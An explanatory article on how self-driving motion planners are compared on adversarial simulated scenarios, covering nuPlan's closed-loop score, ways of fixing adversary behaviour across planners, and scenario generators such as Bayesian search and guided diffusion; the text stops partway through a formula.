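# Comparing self-driving planners on a fixed set of adversarial scenarios

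## The planner, the simulated drive and the score

A planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that turns a description of the surrounding traffic into a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded driving, so researchers who want to compare how planners handle them have to create them in a simulator. In a fixed test, the researchers choose the dangerous scenarios and the scoring rules in advance, run every planner through the same scenarios, and count how often each one fails, usually by causing a collision or leaving the road. The car the planner controls is called the ego vehicle, and the road user that the researchers move in a way meant to endanger it is called the adversary.

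In a typical scenario, a car in the next highway lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane with little room to spare, and in a harder version it also brakes. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested two planners in scenarios like this. Both were trained on the same one million driving scenarios and differed only in the part of the network that combines the road scene with the planned path. Neither planner steered around the other car. When the gap was small, the first sometimes braked hard enough to avoid a crash, but the second often braked too late and hit the car.

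### What goes in and what comes out

Both planners in this example take a list of objects and a map as input, not camera images. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang et al., 2025) introduced the first, Diffusion Planner. Its network receives the recent positions, headings, speeds and sizes of nearby vehicles, the static objects, the lanes (as strings of points with speed limits and traffic-light states) and the lanes that make up the route. The input omits the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration because earlier work had found that planners drive better without them.

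A planner outputs a list of future positions and headings. Most of the planners discussed here are trained and compared on nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes how nuPlan converts a plan into motion. A controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the planned points, and a simple model of a car's movement then advances the ego vehicle. This step stops a planner from gaining points with a path that no real car could drive.

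Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) note in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan to move the car, although many plans reach eight seconds ahead. Newer plans replace the rest before the car reaches it. According to Pal and colleagues, a real vehicle needs 10 to 20 plans a second, so a 15-second run at the lower rate contains 150 plans. The simulator also gives every planner exact object positions and an exact map, so a late reaction to a cut-in cannot come from a missed detection.

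### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recorded drive, which the planner cannot change. The planner produces a plan at each moment, and the score measures how close that plan is to the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle moves as the planner directs, and the planner's next input depends on where the vehicle has ended up. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim. E2E Closed Loop Challenge* argues for closed-loop testing because a small planning error can change later observations, interactions and risk, and open-loop evaluation misses how these effects build up.

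The difference between open-loop and closed-loop scores is large enough to reverse a ranking. Dauner and colleagues trained a small network, PDM-Open, whose only inputs were the centre line of the route and the ego vehicle's recent motion, so it had no information about other traffic. In open loop it scored 86 out of 100, the best of the planners they compared, apart from a replay of the human's own path. In closed loop it scored 50 to 54, and in one illustrated run its errors compounded until the car left the road. A rule-based planner more than twenty years old scored 38 in open loop and 76 to 77 in closed loop. Open-loop testing is even less useful for a cut-in, because the ego vehicle follows the human's recorded path whatever the planner produces, so a late brake can never end in a collision.

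### Families of planner

The old rule-based planner is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. It finds a route through the lane map, follows the centre line, and sets its acceleration from one formula:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here *v* is the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *a* the acceleration limit, *s* the distance to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* a safety margin; the exponent *δ* is a constant set by hand. When a car cuts in, *s* drops suddenly, the last term grows and the acceleration turns negative. nuPlan's version of the formula includes only objects that lie on the planned path or could cross it, so a car that stays in the next lane does not affect the result.

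PDM-Closed, by Dauner and colleagues, extends IDM with a search. It generates 15 candidate plans by combining five target speeds with three sideways offsets, and predicts that all other traffic will keep its current speed and direction. It then simulates four seconds of each plan, scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the plan with the highest score. If that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the planner triggers an emergency stop. It does not change lanes.

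Imitation-learned planners replace the rules with a neural network that copies recorded human driving. *FlowDrive* (2025) describes one such planner, PLUTO, as adding altered copies of the training scenes and contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar scenes alike and different ones apart. The usual weakness of imitation is that a small error takes the car into situations missing from the data, where the network has no human driving to copy.

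Diffusion Planner also learns from human driving, but it produces a plan by starting with random numbers and removing noise, as explained below. Flow Planner, from *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025), uses a similar method called flow matching. Its network learns a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which a noisy path should move to become a realistic one, and the planner follows that velocity from noise to a plan.

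Another approach, borrowed from language models, divides motion into a fixed vocabulary of short movements called motion tokens. A network predicts each road user's next token from everything that has happened so far, and each new token changes the scene from which it predicts all later ones (Nie, Mei and colleagues, *World Models as Adversaries*, 2026). Plan-R1, a planner of this type, first learns to predict the tokens of human drivers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network further, using rewards for such things as avoiding collisions and keeping to the speed limit.

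*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) presents a planner trained by self-play, without human driving data, over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. One network controlled more than a hundred road users at once, from trucks to bicycles, and learned from the experience of all of them. The planner beat the earlier specialist planners on nuPlan and two other benchmarks.

Several learned planners also have a second version, often marked "with refinement", in which hand-written rules correct or filter the network's output. This version can brake where the network alone would not, so anyone comparing planners has to state which version they ran.

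### From noise to a trajectory

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged examples. Zheng and colleagues take the true future paths of the ego vehicle and its nearest neighbours from a recording, write them as one array of numbers *x*⁽⁰⁾, and mix in random noise *ε*:

$$x^{(t)} = \alpha_t\, x^{(0)} + \sigma_t\, \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}$$

At *t* = 0 the array holds the clean paths, and near *t* = 1 it is almost all noise. The network takes the noisy array, *t* and the description of the scene, and predicts the clean paths. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted paths and the real ones.

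On the road there is no recorded future, so the planner starts with an array of pure noise. The network uses this noise and the scene to make a first, rough estimate of the clean paths. The planner moves the array part of the way towards the estimate, which leaves it slightly less noisy, and the network estimates again. After about ten such steps, the array holds smooth paths for all the vehicles. The ego vehicle's path is the plan, and the others are predictions of what the neighbours will do. Researchers can also push the array in a chosen direction at each step, a technique called guidance, which they use to make adversaries as well as plans.

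Two runs on the same scene can differ because they start from different noise. When another car cuts in, some human drivers brake and others change lanes. A network that has to output one path tends towards the average of the two, which may be a bad plan. A diffusion model can represent both, and the starting noise determines which one it outputs. Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, use such a model to predict other traffic. They write the noise removal as a differential equation that has no randomness once the starting point is given.

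In closed loop, a planner can draw a new random sample before each of its 150 plans, and braking slightly less in one second leaves a smaller gap in the next. One rollout (a complete simulated run of one planner through one scenario) may therefore end in a crash that a second rollout would avoid. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner four times on each scenario, and a deterministic planner once.

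### The nuPlan closed-loop score

nuPlan gives each run a score between 0 and 1, which papers usually print as 0 to 100, and a planner's result is the mean over all scenarios. Serious violations act as multipliers. The remaining terms form a weighted average. The table combines the rules that Karnchanachari and colleagues set out with the numerical thresholds for progress and time to collision in *Driving is a Game* (2025).

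| What the simulator checks | Effect on the score of the run |
|---|---|
| At-fault collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist | Zero |
| More than one at-fault collision with objects such as cones | Zero |
| Leaving the drivable area | Zero |
| More than 6 m driven into oncoming traffic | Zero |
| Less than 20% of the human driver's progress | Zero |
| One at-fault collision with an object | Halved |
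| Between 2 m and 6 m driven into oncoming traffic | Halved |
| Time to collision stays above 0.95 s | Weight 5 in the average |
| Progress compared with the human driver | Weight 5 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | Weight 4 |
| Comfort (acceleration, jerk, turning rate) | Weight 2 |

Time to collision is the time until two road users would meet if both kept their current speed and heading. An otherwise perfect run loses 5 of the 16 weight points and scores 69 if its time to collision drops below 0.95 seconds even once. It scores zero if it ends in an at-fault crash.

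nuPlan counts a collision as at-fault if the ego vehicle hits a stopped road user, a road user in front of it, or one in the neighbouring lane while changing lanes. A collision is not at-fault if another car runs into the ego vehicle from behind or strikes it while it stands still. An adversary that has just cut in counts as a vehicle in front, so hitting it is at-fault even if no driver could have stopped in time.

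The mean also doesn't show how a planner fails. A planner that scores 92 in every run gets the same mean as one that drives perfectly in 92% of runs and crashes in the rest. For this reason, *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a success rate, the share of scenarios with a score above zero. This is much closer to what a fixed test counts.

### Test splits, traffic modes and the ceiling

Papers report this score on a few standard sets of scenarios. Val14, compiled by Dauner and colleagues, has 1,118 scenarios of 14 types, such as following a vehicle, turning left or waiting for a pedestrian. Test14-random has a little over 200 scenarios drawn at random from the same types. Test14-hard has the 272 scenarios in which the rule-based PDM planner did worst, so its difficulty partly reflects that planner's weaknesses.

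Each set runs in two modes. In non-reactive mode, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if the ego vehicle is now in their way. In reactive mode, the other vehicles follow IDM, while pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording. Dauner and colleagues consider non-reactive traffic too aggressive and reactive traffic too passive. Karnchanachari and colleagues add that reactive traffic may favour planners built on IDM, because the planner and the other vehicles then drive by the same assumptions.

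These sets are still the standard. *G2DP* (2026), which proposes another diffusion planner, reports results on all three in both modes. But the sets no longer separate good planners. Zhao and Soatto called Val14 saturated in 2025 because every baseline they ran scored between 91 and 92. Their baselines are all versions of PDM-Closed with different ways of predicting traffic and weighing risk, so some similarity in scores was to be expected. Yet the same versions scored from 66 to 84 when pedestrians stepped into the road and cars ran red lights.

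PDM-Closed scores 93 on Val14 in non-reactive mode, and a replay of the human driver's own path scores 94, which leaves little room for higher scores. Part of PDM-Closed's result comes from picking its plans with a scoring function much like nuPlan's own. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) found that PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42 in rarer situations, such as a parked car blocking the lane.

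Learned planners have more room to improve, particularly in reactive mode, but their scores are also close together. On Val14 in non-reactive mode, Diffusion Planner scores 89.87 and Flow Planner 90.43. Over 1,118 scenarios, about six runs falling from a perfect score to zero would produce that gap. In reactive mode they score 82.38 and 83.31, and on Test14-hard they differ by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two planners in the highway example were even closer on Val14 in reactive mode, at 82.82 and 83.09, and the one that more often braked too late scored slightly higher.

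## What to hold fixed in the test

In a closed-loop run each planner chooses its own speed, so when the adversary car cuts in, the ego vehicle may be several metres further back under one planner than under another. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as the same cut-in. Repeating the adversary's exact motion changes the gap in front of the ego vehicle, while keeping the gap the same requires changing the adversary's path and speed. No design keeps both the motion and the gap the same, so testers choose among three compromises.

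| What the tester fixes | Identical for every planner | Can differ between planners |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded motion | The adversary's position at every moment | The gap, the closing speed, and whether the two cars meet at all |
| Script with a trigger | The condition that starts the attack, and the manoeuvre that follows | When and where the attack starts, and whether it starts at all |
| Frozen adversary policy | The rule or network that chooses the adversary's next move | Every movement the adversary makes |

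### Recorded motion

Suppose a tester has recorded a cut-in against a car driving at 15 m/s. Three seconds into the recording, the adversary completes its lane change 6 m in front of that car, a gap of 0.4 seconds. The tester replays this motion to a planner that starts from the same place but drives at 12 m/s. After three seconds, the planner is 9 m further back than the recorded car was, so the gap is 15 m, or 1.25 seconds, and the adversary is pulling away at 15 m/s. The planner doesn't need to brake, so the run counts as a success however late it would have braked. A planner driving at 18 m/s is instead 9 m further forward than the recorded car, and the adversary merges into its side.

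In this example, the slow planner passed because the attack missed it, although slow driving does make real crashes easier to avoid because the car needs less road to stop. A failure rate that counts only collisions would not show that the attack missed. Neither would nuPlan's minimum-progress rule, since a car at 12 m/s still covers 80% of the distance.

Testers can limit drift from the recording by starting every planner at the recorded position and speed and placing the attack early. A planner that starts at 15 m/s and eases off at 1 m/s² is half a metre behind the recording after one second, but 4.5 m behind after three. Logging the gap at the cut-in for every rollout also helps, because readers can then see which planners faced the attack.

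The adversary's motion can be calculated instead of taken from a real drive. Zeng and colleagues start from an ordinary scene, calculate an attack on the ego vehicle as it drives in that scene, and fix the attack before calculating any response. The attack therefore targets an ego vehicle that has not yet reacted, and it does not depend on how any planner brakes. When they instead optimised the adversary against an ego vehicle that was already responding, the adversary in one example kept adjusting to the response, cut in and braked to a standstill. Fixing the attack first avoids this, but a stored attack still fits only planners that drive roughly like the original ego vehicle until the attack begins.

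Replay can also produce crashes that are weak evidence about the planner, because recorded road users never react. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four planners that drive from sensor data through reconstructed real scenes, and found that replaying the recorded traffic inflated the collision rate but under-counted the collisions that the ego vehicle caused. In its alternative, each car follows its recorded path until something blocks it, brakes by the IDM formula, and then returns to its recorded timetable. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* describes a similar problem in nuPlan, where replayed pedestrians may walk into an ego vehicle that has strayed from the original car's path.

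Replaying the adversary's recorded motion lets anyone repeat the test exactly. The adversary's whole path is also known before any planner runs, so the tester can first check whether a good driver could avoid the crash.

### A script with a trigger

A trigger ties the start of the attack to the ego vehicle. For example, the script might have another car start to cut in when the gap falls below 10 m and change lanes at a set sideways speed. If a planner arrives late, the attack also starts late, whereas a recorded attack would already be over.

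The attack may still never start. Suppose the adversary starts 25 m ahead in the next lane, drives at 13 m/s, and attacks when the gap drops to 10 m. A planner driving at 15 m/s gains 2 m every second and triggers the attack after 7.5 seconds, while one driving at 12 m/s falls further behind and never triggers it. If the tester counts that run as a success, the slow planner again looks robust. Runs in which the trigger did not fire need to be counted separately.

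Even when the trigger fires for every planner, a fixed trigger distance gives faster planners less time to react. Ten metres takes 0.67 seconds to cover at 15 m/s and 0.5 seconds at 20 m/s. This may be the right way to treat a planner that selected a higher speed. If the tester would rather give every planner the same time to react, the trigger can be set in seconds instead of metres, and the trigger distance will then vary with speed.

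*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026), a comparison of diffusion planners, used a library of 54 scripts: 42 cut-ins, 8 cut-outs (in which the other car leaves the lane) and 4 braking cases. Four numbers define each script: the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's speed, its sideways speed and the starting gap. The researchers placed the scripted car in 200 recorded scenes per script and calculated its future path from the four numbers. On the cut-ins, the base planner's plans collided in 17.0% of cases, and one fine-tuned version's plans collided in 39.8%.

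These scripts also set the ego vehicle's speed, so no planner can avoid a scenario by arriving late. However, each test covers only one plan and never reaches a second decision, so a planner that would brake gently and then harder gets no credit for the harder braking. The paper presents the percentages only as relative comparisons.

### A frozen adversary policy

A frozen policy is a rule or trained network that chooses the adversary's action at each step and that the tester keeps the same for every planner. In the example above, the rule could be "move 6 m ahead of the ego vehicle, then merge". The adversary would slow down for the planner driving at 12 m/s and cut in as closely as it does on the planner driving at 15 m/s, so neither planner could pass just because the attack missed.

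Even when the adversary follows the same rule in every test, it can attack each planner differently. Suppose it merges only where it has room, and two planners are following other cars. One keeps 30 m behind the car in front, so the adversary cuts in. The other keeps 10 m behind. The adversary is 5 m long and has to leave 6 m behind it, so it doesn't fit and stays in its own lane. The planner that follows too closely finishes without a crash because it never faced the cut-in.

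The simulated pedestrians of Li and colleagues show how this can arise without any hostile intent. Near the kerb, a pedestrian steps onto the road within a short time Δ*t* with probability

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}$$

where *λ* depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, and a few other quantities. The researchers fitted most of the weights to recorded pedestrians. They prefer this to a trigger at a fixed time or distance because the pedestrian responds to the car's actual speed and position. For a comparison of planners, however, it means that a car which slows down may bring a pedestrian into the road, while one that keeps its speed may pass an empty crossing.

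Pal and colleagues combined a policy with triggers. In their highway scenarios, the cut-in begins once the two cars are a set distance apart along the road. From then on, a guided diffusion model generates a new path for the adversary at each timestep as the ego vehicle reacts. They selected 25 scenes using criteria, such as a nearby vehicle in the adjacent lane, that they had set before evaluating either planner. Because they applied the criteria by hand, they do not rule out unintentional selection bias.

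If the attacking policy samples at random, as a diffusion model does, even the same planner can meet a different attack on a second run unless the tester fixes the random numbers. Attacks can still differ between planners even with those numbers fixed, because the policy's input changes as soon as the two ego vehicles move differently.

Few papers measure how much the attacks differ in practice. Nie and colleagues come closest. They trained an adversary policy, froze it, and ran it against seven planners on Test14-hard, with at most two adversaries active at a time. The average number active was between 1.92 and 1.94 for every planner. A feasibility check replaced between 49.8% and 50.5% of the proposed movements with normal driving, depending on the planner. So the adversary was about equally active against all seven. However, these averages do not include the gaps or closing speeds, so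 equally frequent attacks may not have been equally hard.

The policy lowered every planner's score, by between 1.25 points for PDM-Closed and 4.15 for Plan-R1, the planner it had trained against. PDM-Closed's collision sub-score rose from 87.7 to 89.0, while its progress fell from 74.0 to 70.4. The adversaries may have obstructed it more than they endangered it. A tester who reports only the overall score would not distinguish a planner that was endangered from one that was obstructed.

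### InterPlan and InterPlan-LongTail

Many tests fix the behavior of different road users in different ways. For example, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* introduced InterPlan, a benchmark of 80 scenarios that combines stationary obstacles, pedestrians who move when triggered, and traffic controlled by frozen policies.

Before building the benchmark, its makers checked whether existing data had enough hard cases. They ran PDM-Closed on Val14 and examined the 51 scenarios in which it scored below 60. Twenty were simulation failures, in which the ego vehicle began off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object appeared without warning. In eight, other cars drove unrealistically, for instance through a red light. In another 13, the planner failed at something basic, such as getting away from a stop line. That left six collisions with replayed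 pedestrians and four at merges, where the simulated cars ignored vehicles in the neighbouring lane that was about to join theirs. A set of scenarios chosen only because a planner scored badly would have consisted mostly of simulator faults.

So they edited nuPlan scenes instead. They left the ego vehicle's starting state unchanged and added traffic cones, parked cars, stopped buses, crashed vehicles or pedestrians, or gave the planner a new destination. InterPlan has ten scenarios of each of eight types:

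- passing a construction zone
- passing an accident
- reacting to a pedestrian who crosses outside a crossing
- edging around a parked vehicle
- overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane
- changing lanes in light, medium or dense traffic (three types)

The ego vehicle triggers the pedestrians as it approaches, so every planner has a chance to react. They appear where a driver might expect them, for example at a bus stop. In the lane-change scenarios, the other cars are either cautious, braking as soon as the ego vehicle starts to enter their lane, or assertive, reacting only when it has fully merged. For each traffic density, three scenarios use cautious cars, three use assertive ones and four use a random mixture.

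The makers also changed the scoring. A planner that gets stuck in front of an obstacle scores zero, completed lane changes earn credit, and the penalty for driving in the oncoming lane does not apply where the ego vehicle has to use that lane. Otherwise a planner could score well by stopping before every obstacle, or lose points for taking the only way around one.

Nie and colleagues built a second set, InterPlan-LongTail, with the same editing tools and without changing the simulator or its scoring code. They took ten base scenes and applied eight interaction templates to each, which again gives 80 scenarios. Every one includes at least one added pedestrian:

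| Template | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian close ahead on a straight road, dense traffic, assertive cars | 10 |
| The same with a mixture of cars | 10 |
| The same with cautious cars | 10 |
| Left turn, yielding to a pedestrian, dense traffic | 10 |
| Right turn, yielding to a pedestrian, dense traffic | 10 |
| Left turn with yielding, medium traffic | 10 |
| Straight on with yielding, medium traffic | 10 |
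| Two pedestrians, one after the other | 10 |

The researchers left out blocked roads and stationary obstacles because they wanted situations that a planner could still recover from. The suite they describe as frozen has a fixed list of base scenes and fixed edits to each one (the destination, the traffic density, the behaviour of the other cars and the added pedestrians). The other cars' movements still depend on what the ego vehicle does.

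A fixed set of eighty scenarios can contain fewer than eighty different tests. The first three templates differ only in how the surrounding cars behave, and Plan-R1 averaged exactly 33.30 on each. The other cars' behavior apparently made no difference to that planner, so those 30 scenarios were close to ten scenarios run three times. The planner that Nie and colleagues trained scored 42.0, 41.2 and 42.1 on the same three templates, so the other cars' behavior made little difference to it either.

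### Attacks made for each planner

The alternative, which is common, is to search for an entirely new attack against each planner. Of the seven earlier methods that Zeng and colleagues compare with their own, four aim the attack at the planner under test. The other three aim it at an ego vehicle whose motion they generate together with the attack.

Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues published an early comparison of this kind in *Safe-Sim* (2024). They attacked five planners with a diffusion model that redirected the adversary towards the ego vehicle every half second. The planners included BITS, a hybrid of learning and rules, a rule-based planner that follows the lane graph, and a simple network that imitates human driving.

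| Planner | Collided with the adversary | Collided with other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| BITS | 16.4% | 19.4% |
| PDM-Closed | 26.9% | 50.7% |
| Lane-graph planner | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| Imitation network | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| IDM | 49.3% | 58.2% |

Chang and colleagues attribute IDM's high collision rate to its focus on vehicles near its own lane. The adversary hit IDM at an average relative speed close to zero, and the other four planners at averages of 2.5 to 3.1 m/s. Collision rates alone don't distinguish slow scrapes from faster impacts.

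The ranking depends on which collisions the reader counts. PDM-Closed ranks second on collisions with the adversary but fourth on collisions with everyone else, because it hit bystanders in half of the scenes. The researchers note that the ego planner was not at fault in some of the collisions. The set was also small. All ten percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 67 scenes, and if that was the total, the lane-graph planner and the imitation network differ by three crashes.

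Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, made the dependence on the planner explicit. Their platform runs each drive twice. In the first run all other vehicles repeat a recording, and the platform stores the path that the tested planner takes. A prediction model then proposes 32 future paths for one nearby vehicle, and the platform gives each path a score:

$$\text{score} = p \cdot c^{\,w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J}$$

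Here *p* is how likely the prediction model considers the path, *c* is higher the sooner the path would collide with the stored ego path, *J* measures how jerky the motion is, and the two *w* terms are weights. In the second run the vehicle follows the path with the highest score. This design addresses the weakness of recorded motion. Geng and colleagues chose it because planners drive differently, and an attack that suits one may miss another.

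UniAD and VAD are two planners that drive from camera images. In a test on 500 recorded drives, UniAD completed 87% and VAD 81% without the adversary. With it, UniAD completed 40% and VAD 41%. But the two planners faced different adversaries. UniAD may have lost its lead because it copes worse with attacks in general, or because the prediction model produced better attacks on the paths that UniAD tends to take.

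### An exam or a search for failures

Testing every planner on the same scenarios lets the tester see which one does better on them. If one planner crashes in a scenario and another doesn't, the tester can look at what they did differently. The tester can also add a new planner a year later without attacking the old ones again. However, a planner can pass every scenario and still have a fault that none of them exposes.

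A per-planner attack measures how easily each planner can be broken. This is often the more useful result for a team preparing one planner for the road, because it produces failures the team can study and fix. It also prevents a planner from scoring well just because it happened to be somewhere else when a stored attack arrived.

A planner's crash rate under attack depends on the attacker as much as on the planner. Nie and colleagues adapted several published attack methods to their simulator. Versions that tried four candidate attacks and kept the most damaging caused more disruption than versions that tried only one, but were somewhat less realistic. A low crash rate can therefore result from a sound planner or from an attacker that tried few attacks. Allowing the same number of attempts against each planner removes one source of unfairness, but the same search may still work better against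 some planners than others.

Figures in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) show how far this can distort a ranking. One of the "planners" in that comparison replays the human driver's path, another holds a constant velocity, and neither reacts to traffic. In the original scenes, the human path led to at-fault collisions 0.02% of the time and constant velocity 8.00%. Under attacks made for each, the rates were 19.50% and 17.25%, so by that measure constant velocity is slightly safer than the human path.

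A tester can also combine the two designs by storing the attacks found against several planners and running every planner through all of them. Each stored attack then has the limits of recorded motion, and the choice of which planners to attack affects which planners do well on the test.

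## Generating the adversarial scenarios

A generator has to find adversary motion that endangers the ego vehicle but that a real car could carry out, and preferably motion that resembles what drivers do. An adversary that can move in any way can easily hit the ego vehicle, for instance by instantly jumping 4 m sideways, but such a crash is no evidence about the planner.

### Searching over possible motions

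One way is to try many drivable paths and keep the most dangerous one. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) does this for complete driving systems that plan from lidar (laser distance measurements). It takes a recorded scene, changes the path of a nearby car, simulates what the lidar would then have measured, runs the driving system on the altered data and scores its plan. Then it tries another path.

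To keep the paths drivable, they describe the adversary with a bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. At each timestep the search chooses an acceleration *a* and a change in the curvature *κ*, which is one divided by the turning radius. The model works out the speed *v*, the heading *θ* and the position from these:

$$v \leftarrow v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + v\kappa\,\Delta t, \qquad x \leftarrow x + v\cos\theta\,\Delta t, \qquad y \leftarrow y + v\sin\theta\,\Delta t$$

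The search can also shift the car's starting state slightly, but after that the car's motion must be continuous. Turns have a radius of at least 5 m, and the sideways acceleration, *v*²*κ*, where *v* is speed and *κ* is the curvature of the path, stays below 3 m/s². At 15 m/s, the acceleration limit is much stricter than the 5 m limit and raises the minimum radius to 75 m. The search also keeps braking below 2 m/s², which is too gentle for this kind of adversary to make an emergency stop in front of the ego vehicle.

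Before the search begins, Wang and colleagues sample 200,000 paths for the chosen car. They discard any that leave the road, hit another road user or collide with the human driver's recorded path. Whenever the search proposes a path, they replace it with the closest remaining sample.

Each trial gets an adversarial loss, which rises as the plan gets worse:

$$L = L_{\text{human}} + \sum_t L_{\text{collision}}(t) + \sum_t L_{\text{other}}(t)$$

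The first term grows as the plan departs from the human driver's path, the second when the plan leads to a collision, and the third with lane violations, hard acceleration and jerk. Most experiments used only the first two terms, because collisions were the main concern and those two terms alone produced slightly more collisions.

The search has no access to the inside of the driving system, so it cannot calculate which change to the path would raise the loss. Bayesian optimisation instead learns from earlier trials by fitting a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to their results. For any untested path, the model predicts the loss and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The search adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted loss, tries the path with the highest total, adds the result to its data and repeats. The first 20 of the 75 trials only provide data for the initial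 fit. At the end, the path with the highest loss becomes the attack.

Wang and colleagues compared this with other search methods on one driving system, which collided in 8.5% of the original scenes:

| Search method | Trials per scene | GPU-hours | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 0.06 | 28.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 1.33 | 23.3% |
| Gradient estimation (NES) | 400 | 0.33 | 19.1% |
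| Random search | 100 | 0.08 | 14.7% |
| Gradient estimation (bandit) | 100 | 0.08 | 14.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 32.0% for what appears to be the same Bayesian search, but either figure would be the highest in the table. The genetic algorithm, which creates new paths from the best earlier ones, found fewer collisions in 1,600 trials than Bayesian optimisation found in 75, so the number of trials is a poor guide to the strength of an attack. The collision rate rose slightly with two adversaries but fell to 26.9% with five, possibly because the search had too few feasible paths for so many cars at once.

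All of this happened in open loop. Each attack targets a single five-second plan, and a system that replans might escape it.

A path can also obey the bicycle model and still be unlike anything a driver would do. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by searching within a learned model of traffic. Its system, STRIVE, represents each road user's future as a short list of numbers, which a network trained on recorded driving converts into a path. The search adjusts these numbers to bring some vehicle closer to the ego vehicle, and penalizes numbers that are unlikely in real traffic. It gives the most weight to whichever vehicle is nearest to a collision, rather than picking the adversary in advance. The adversary's average acceleration was 0.98 m/s² and it entered areas outside the road in 10.8% of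 scenarios, compared with 2.00 m/s² and 16.5% for a search over the bicycle model alone.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic already produces realistic paths, so a tester can steer it towards danger instead of searching from scratch. Pal and colleagues write the goal as a new probability distribution:

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the model's estimate of how likely the paths *x* are in ordinary traffic. The tester defines the energy *E*(*x*) to be low when the adversary does what the tester wants. *β* sets how much weight the energy gets, and at *β* = 0 the model produces ordinary traffic.

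Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \nabla \log q(x) - \beta\,\nabla E(x)$$

The trained network supplies the first term, which moves the paths towards realistic traffic. The second term moves them towards lower energy. Adding a manoeuvre requires a new formula for *E*, but no retraining.

The formula for *E* applies to clean paths, but the array is noisy during most of the sampling. The generator therefore calculates *E* on the network's current estimate of the clean paths, which is reliable only when little noise is left, so Pal and colleagues apply the guidance late. They also use 20 denoising steps instead of the usual 10 and place more of them near the end, so that the guidance can be applied more times.

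### The lane-change energy, worked through

For a cut-in, the energy is the mean squared distance between the adversary and the centre line of the ego vehicle's lane:

$$E_{\text{lane}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \delta(k)^2$$

*N* is the number of points in the predicted path, and *δ*(*k*) is the sideways distance at point *k*. Suppose a path has three points, at 3.5, 2 and 0.5 m from the centre line. The squares are 12.25, 4 and 0.25, so the energy is their mean, 5.5. If the car stayed in its own lane, 3.5 m from the line throughout, the energy would be 12.25.

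With *β* = 1, the difference of 6.75 multiplies the odds of changing lanes rather than staying in lane by *e*^6.75, or about 850, compared with ordinary traffic. If staying in lane was originally 1,000 times as likely under the model, the two would become almost equally likely. With *β* = 0.1, the factor is only about 2, and the adversary would nearly always stay in its lane.

The gradient at each point is 2*δ*/3, which gives 2.33, 1.33 and 0.33. It points away from the centre line, the direction in which the energy rises. Guidance subtracts it, so all three points move towards the ego vehicle's lane, and the farthest moves seven times as far as the nearest. A step of 0.15 times the gradient shifts the points to 3.15, 1.8 and 0.45 m and lowers the energy to about 4.5.

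The energy alone would move the whole path onto the centre line, including the first point, which the car could not reach in time. The network's term counteracts this because no recorded car moves that way. The adversary then follows the path using a controller and a bicycle model, as the ego vehicle does in the simulator.

### Braking, collision courses and combinations

The braking energy penalises the adversary for getting too far along the road:

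$$E_{\text{brake}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \max\big(s(k) - k\,v^*\Delta t,\; 0\big)^2$$

*s*(*k*) is the distance the car has covered by point *k*, and *v*\* is the target speed. If the predicted path continues at 15 m/s and the target is 13 m/s, the car is 2 m too far ahead after one second and 4 m after two. With one point per second, the energy is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, and the guidance pulls the later point back harder. A car already slower than the target gets no penalty. The generator lowers the target gradually, so the adversary slows down smoothly instead of stopping abruptly.

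At intersections, Pal and colleagues use an energy based on time to collision:

$$E_{\text{TTC}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{t(k)^2}{2\lambda_t} - \frac{d(k)^2}{2\lambda_d}\right)$$

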